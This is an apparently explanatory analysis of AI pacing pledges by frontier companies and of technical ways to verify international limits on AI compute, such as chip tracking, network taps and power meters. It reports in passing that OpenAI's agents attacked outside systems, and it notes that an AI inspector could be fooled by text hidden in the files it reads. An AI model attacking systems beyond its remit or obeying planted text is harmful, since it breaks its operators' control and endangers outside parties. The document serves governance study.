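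A freeze would protect the leading company by keeping every company in its current place, while a common ceiling would let the others catch up. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes the law's five parts as risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one, and capability thresholds. The waiting period would most restrict whichever company had the best model, so it is hard to see how it would favor Anthropic. But a rich company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier.

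Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees do, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's funders pay them more, they will depend on those funders. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

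METR's first months at Anthropic offer some evidence against the most pessimistic view. In November, the month Anthropic first sold shares to the public, METR published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A captured auditor probably wouldn't have chosen to publish that, although it may have appealed to investors. But METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings. Amodei partly concedes Karpf's point by proposing a law that would let government testers or licensed auditors block a release or even a training run.

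Antitrust law could block a pact among companies, as it could a merger, because a promise not to train a stronger model before a certain date could look like an agreement to produce less. The law lets a company slow down alone, and it generally lets rivals lobby together for a rule that would slow them all. Amodei's approach of going through Congress is therefore legally safer than OpenAI's common limits would be if the companies agreed on them among themselves. It is also slower, and this administration has shown little interest in new rules.

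Even a legal pact made in good faith would leave some developers out. No Chinese company signed the accord, and neither did Amazon, which develops its own models. If the signatories slowed down, these developers could overtake them, as the third firm does when it joins two that are pacing themselves. The danger is smaller if the outsiders depend on distillation, since they would have to wait for the leaders to release their models. But Moonshot and Z.ai can do much more than copy, and a pause of a few months might be enough for them to catch up.

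### Has anyone slowed down?

Two of the six companies that signed the accord say they have slowed development. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's account does not give the length of the pause. The pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, so it may have been more an emergency response than an example of pacing.

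Anthropic's steps are better evidence of restraint by choice, because Amodei says that no incident prompted them. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh adds that over 100 technical employees are moving from capability work to safety and security. These steps go a little further than Anthropic's stock-market filing, which made most of its pacing depend on the rest of the industry. But Amodei calls them experiments, and Anthropic could end them at any time.

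A six-week delay is substantial when the leading companies are only a few months apart. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which is weak evidence that a company can slow down a little without an immediate fall in its share price. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced anything similar.

Anthropic's other step is much smaller than it sounds. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would start with 60 to 90 days. Researchers can presumably keep working with the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days:

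| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore delays progress most when AI is speeding up its own development most sharply, which is when Amodei wants it to work. But even then, a 14-day wait gains very little time. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that six more generations of Claude would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. If all progress stopped during each wait, the six waits would gain 84 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research and work continued with the old model during the wait, they would gain only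 42 days.

Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop building advanced AI, whatever its rivals do. In November, others defended that position against the writer Scott Alexander, who had argued against stopping alone. Amodei also rejects it, because he thinks a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If every rival would keep racing anyway, a company that stopped would remove only the danger from its own models. But if some rivals would rather stop too, stopping would convince them better than anything the company could sign.

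## Limits on development that can be checked

A company or country can announce that it has stopped training and continue in secret. A rival that believes the announcement and slows down will fall behind. For rivals to accept a limit, they therefore need verification, meaning technical or human checks that each side is complying.

The checks can deter cheating without catching every breach. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses a rule from cryptography about cheaters who want to stay hidden. They will not cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss they would suffer if caught, is greater than the expected gain. Suppose a secret training run is worth 20 units to a state. If being caught would mean a loss of 100 units, perhaps through lost access to chips, any chance of detection above 20% would deter it. If being caught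 would bring only a protest and a loss of 25 units, the chance must be above 80%.

### What to limit

Most proposals limit compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the reasons: frontier AI requires it, and large clusters of chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Compute is usually measured by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit training compute: two to 10^27 operations, one to 10^25 and one to 10^24. The lowest limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe AI.

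Governments could also limit other things, but a rule that stops a developer from training a dangerous model may do nothing about one that copies it:

| Limit on | Effect on a trainer | Effect on a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Stops runs above the ceiling | Little, since copying takes far less compute |
| Number of chips | Slows all its work | Limits how many copies it can run |
| Automated AI research | Slows the next model | Stops it from using a copied model to build a better one |
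| Release | None on models it uses itself | Denies it downloads and answers to learn from, but not stolen weights |
| Security | None | Makes theft harder, but not distillation |

In its 23 recommendations on automated AI research, published in 2026, the American think tank Institute for Progress points out that limits on chips also weaken distillation, since a small model learns less from a much larger one. A ceiling on training holds copiers back indirectly, because nobody has a stronger model for them to copy. But only rules on security and release can keep copiers from getting dangerous models that already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes a treaty that combines a compute threshold with audits of models and of information security.

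### Counting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to check that the declared uses of compute are what their owners say they are and comply with the rules. The second is to check for undeclared uses, in known data centers or hidden ones. Inspectors need to do both well, because a cheater will exploit whichever check is weaker.

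A chip registry is the natural starting point, because very few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could record every new chip and follow it to its data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that in the worst case governments could halt production.

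Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

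A registry also goes out of date when someone moves a chip. A trusted server can check where the chip is by sending it a signed message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) examines checks on where chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which could be in place in about a year. These checks are designed for American export controls but could also support an international agreement.

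### Finding a hidden data center

Satellites and electricity records can reveal undeclared chips. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. An automatic classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data center above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

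Electricity records have a similar limit. A data center uses power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold storage warehouses and some factories. A container of chips drawing 100 kilowatts would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10^27 operations or more. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a cheater would need about 320,000 of them to finish the smallest banned run in that time. The site would be very hard to hide, because the chips would draw some 320 megawatts, as much as a quarter of a million American homes, and would make up 1.6% of the world's supply.

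But better methods keep reducing the compute needed for the same result. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two years cut the requirement by a factor of nine, to about 36,000 chips. IFP thinks the efficiency of training may be rising at least tenfold a year, once improvements in data and later training are included. These are the chips needed to get the original result in 90 days:

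| Years after the treaty | Three times as efficient each year | Ten times as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320,000 | 320,000 |
| 1 | 107,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 320 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner tries to hide them, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. In the slower case, the number of chips needed in the example enters that range soon after the first year. It falls below 10,000, where even an undisguised site is hard to spot, a little over three years after the treaty begins. A cheater willing to wait longer for the result could manage with 10,000 chips sooner. At the two-year mark, that many chips would produce the result in 11 months instead of three.

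The legal ceiling would have to fall at the same rate, to about 1.1 × 10^26 operations after two years in the slower case, or a banned model would become legal to train. Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 operations is already too low for satellites to enforce, because 320 chips can reach it in 90 days. They propose moving AI chips into monitored sites and tracking new ones from the factory, and Koopmanschap and Barten adopt this proposal. Detection would then matter mainly at the start, when states must find the chips their rivals failed to declare.

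How serious this is depends on the purpose of the limit. A limit that becomes unenforceable after three years may be enough if it is meant to give defenders two years to repair software. But if the purpose is to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to control it, the checks have to keep working for as long as that research takes.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can already count the chips in a declared data center, watch who goes in and confirm that the power is off. Switching off all the chips at a site is the one check that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable whatever the owner tries. It is harder to let a data center run while making sure that it does only what the agreement allows. IFP thinks governments that wanted a dependable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or shutdowns.

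One solution is to keep records that inspectors can check later. Cankaya's proposed system works in three steps:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, copy the data moving between the chips and the outside, and calculate a hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record.
2. The owner keeps the records and gives the inspectors only the hashes.
3. The inspectors choose some records at random. The owner enters them into an isolated computer, which compares them with the hashes, repeats the calculations and reports only what both sides have agreed to reveal.

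Random sampling makes it practical to check the records. If 1% of them hide forbidden work, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those. If only 0.01% do, the chance falls to 3%, but on a cluster of 100,000 chips, that much forbidden work is equivalent to the output of only ten chips.

The system is still mostly a design, though in principle engineers could build all of it from existing parts and attach it to existing data centers. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system for repeating calculations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to record all traffic between a cluster and the outside world. One unsolved problem is that the same AI calculation can give slightly different results when repeated, so an honest owner may fail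 a check.

Chips could also keep the records themselves. Nvidia's latest chips can already report securely on some of the code they run, and Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could eventually give the most precise evidence. But China would have to trust a chip designed in America, or the United States would have to trust one made in China. Owners might also have to replace older chips. Cankaya thinks neither side should rely on a processor it had not made itself, even after an inspection.

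Power meters avoid much of this problem because they are simple and sit outside the chip. Training tends to use more power than serving customers, with large peaks when thousands of chips work in step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the idea by measuring the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. However, an owner could disguise training as ordinary service, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats the meters' effectiveness against a determined cheater as an open question. Similarly, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that software that classifies workloads is accurate when the owner cooperates, but that nobody has systematically tested it against evasion.

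Even a meter that no one has tampered with has a margin of error. If it can measure the computation done by a 100,000-chip data center only to within 5%, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which in 90 days comes to 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than the ceiling in one of the proposals and 16 times the ceiling in another.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install purpose-built devices and set up a data center that both sides trust to analyze the results.

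### People who know

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new technology, and they can expose both hidden data centers and false records at declared ones. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs close to ready but cannot tell how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person at a secret site has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is over 99% with 500 staff, but 39% with 50. AI that does more of the engineering would reduce the number of staff who could report the site. In a police state, employees may also stay silent out of fear because they have no safe way to contact an inspector.

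Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission. IFP wants American agencies to track where foreign rivals keep large amounts of compute and how they use it, partly because an agreement may come before the technical checks are ready. But an agency that reveals how it discovered a violation may lose its source, so it can be hard to convince third countries that the violation happened.

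Baker and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of catching a breach, the cheater has a one-in-eight chance of escaping all of them. This works only where all three methods apply, and a tap or meter in a declared data center cannot reveal a hidden one.

### Inference and small experiments

All these methods work best on large training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and acknowledge that AI may be dangerous at a smaller scale. Inference (running a finished model) is much harder to detect. A stolen model could find software flaws or design a weapon while running on a few machines in an ordinary-looking building.

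Automated research is especially hard to limit because it is largely inference. An AI agent writing code for the next model uses the same chips in much the same way as one writing code for a customer, so power meters would probably not detect the difference. Taps that record a model's inputs and outputs could reveal it in declared data centers. Cankaya designed his system for this harder case, in which the owner runs a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

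Small experiments can also produce better algorithms that make a ceiling obsolete. Restricting these experiments would require someone to judge the purpose of each one, which may not be visible in the code. IFP warns that it may be impossible, even in principle, to verify compliance with a rule that allows reinforcement learning only if it makes models safer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that studying these gaps is itself risky, because the results could show people how to evade the restrictions.

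### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspector who can read a model's weights can copy them, so careless verification could cause the leak that a security rule is meant to prevent. It could also expose customers' data and a company's best ideas. States have often refused inspections for such reasons, and AI companies have at least as much sensitive information to protect.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. One side can run an agreed program on its private data, reveal only the answer, and prove that it used the right program and the right data. Lawfare describes how this could support a treaty between the United States and China. The answer might be that a model had passed a safety test, or that no run had exceeded the ceiling. But these proofs are still far too slow for frontier models. In one set of prize competitions, engineers made the underlying methods two to 11 times as fast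 on average, and 150 times as fast in one category.

Cankaya's isolated computer is one cheaper substitute, and an AI inspector is another. An AI system that both sides trust would read the secret files and answer a narrow question, such as whether anyone had broken the agreement. Its memory would then be wiped. The owner of the files might try to fool the system with text hidden in them, so IFP would not rely on an AI inspector alone.

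Verification and security can conflict, because every device an inspector installs is another possible way in for a thief. IFP therefore recommends two separate pilot data centers, one that outsiders can check as fully as possible and one that meets the highest standards against theft. A treaty that demanded both full checking and the highest security in the same building would need technology that nobody has yet demonstrated.

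### What follows a breach

Detecting violations deters them only if a penalty follows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves enforcement to states. An AI agency that worked the same way would have little power over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, because each can veto the Council's decisions.

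The most credible penalty for cheating is that the other side also stops complying. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, and withdrew in 2019 after failing to change Russia's behavior. In AI, this threat is strong if the cheater has gained only a few weeks but weak if it already has a decisive lead. States could also cut off the cheater's chips and repairs or sabotage its project, though this would risk escalation.

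Quick detection and response therefore matter more than they did with missiles. The training run in the example takes 90 days. If inspectors need two months to find it and governments spend another two arguing, the cheater will have finished the run and can hide copies of the weights where inspectors will never find them.

Some hardware could shorten the delay by enforcing the limit directly. A chip might need a new license every few weeks and stop working without one, so the cheater would lose the use of its chips unless it could bypass the license requirement. But whoever controlled the licenses could shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

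Mistakes are another danger, because a hash mismatch may result from cheating, a faulty device or a stray cosmic ray. If states treat every error as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if they excuse every error, cheaters will learn to imitate faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more, that ends with a decision about whether the mismatch was accidental or deliberate. Refusing to take the next step can count as a breach, as it does in nuclear inspections.

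### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without verification. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. More than 100 countries eventually joined. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, then greatly expanded its secret weapons program, using a civilian organization called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

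The program employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West learned its extent only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted to the program in 1992. The chance that any one employee would talk must have been far below the 1% a year in the earlier example. The Soviet case also suggests that research is hard to check when it fits into ordinary-looking buildings and has peaceful uses, as AI research does.

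Inspections helped with chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023, but this did not rule out undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, yet international investigators later held its air force responsible for further chemical attacks.

IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, but discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq also had a large secret weapons program. States then gave the agency broader powers to look for undeclared sites. An AI agreement that monitored only declared data centers would likewise miss secret ones.

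The most encouraging precedent may be the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. The American military research agency had already started Project Vela to develop the detectors. A comparable AI treaty would limit very large training runs but not small experiments. The test ban also shows the weakness of this approach, since both countries continued testing underground for decades.

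*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) discusses Anthropic's June call for a collective pause, in which the company warned that past verification systems took decades to build and that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Small runs are easier to conceal, but the example's 320,000 chips would be harder to hide than a silo. Anthropic's point about time is stronger, because a ceiling is easiest to check before more efficient algorithms make the dangerous run small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

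### Tools to build, and the case against a treaty

By an optimistic count that IFP cites, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. IFP does not recommend a slowdown now, but it wants the tools to exist if governments decide they need one. Without them, it argues, "pacing" could come to mean a complete pause, because governments would have no way to check a narrower limit. Its main proposals are:

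- **A consortium:** CAISI and the AI industry would jointly run an organization to build and test verification tools.
- **Hardware:** Companies would lend equipment to researchers, who struggle to afford it. One rack of the latest chips can cost more than $3 million.
- **A contest in cheating:** Teams would get small clusters, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that someone else had.
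- **A pilot:** The consortium would coordinate the construction of a complete data center that outsiders can verify.
- **Talks with China:** The two governments would use their new AI dialogue to discuss which tools each would accept.

The last proposal has some support in both countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), written by researchers in China and the West, examines how to turn broad safety goals into claims that either side could check. It also calls for research that both would trust.

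Dodge and Hochberg argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026). They say that arms control relies on distinct weapons that inspectors can count, and that AI has no equivalent. The same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. They also expect a treaty to bind only the United States, because American courts would make American companies obey it while China's government would help Chinese companies cheat, giving China time to catch up. They would rather the United States deny China chips and chipmaking tools and develop AI as fast as possible.

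They are largely right about limits on how people use a model, which are the hardest to check. They go too far in including computing power among the things that inspectors cannot limit. Chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make, and the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg favor also depend on knowing where they are. By their own account, smuggling and remote access undermine those controls too. (According to a note at the end of the article, the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section that contains the argument about verification, with editing by the authors.)

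Their historical argument is mainly about political will. The Allies knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars and did little about it, so better detectors would not have helped. The same could happen with AI if the American government found evidence of cheating but did not want to give up a trade deal. A country can reduce that risk by keeping the ability to resume development quickly, though a rival may see this as preparation to cheat.

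Martin and Kelly (2026) disagree, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. IFP's contest would be a useful test of the technical part of this dispute, since it would pay skilled people to find out how much computing they can hide. IFP concedes that even the best teams would be weaker opponents than a major state's intelligence service.
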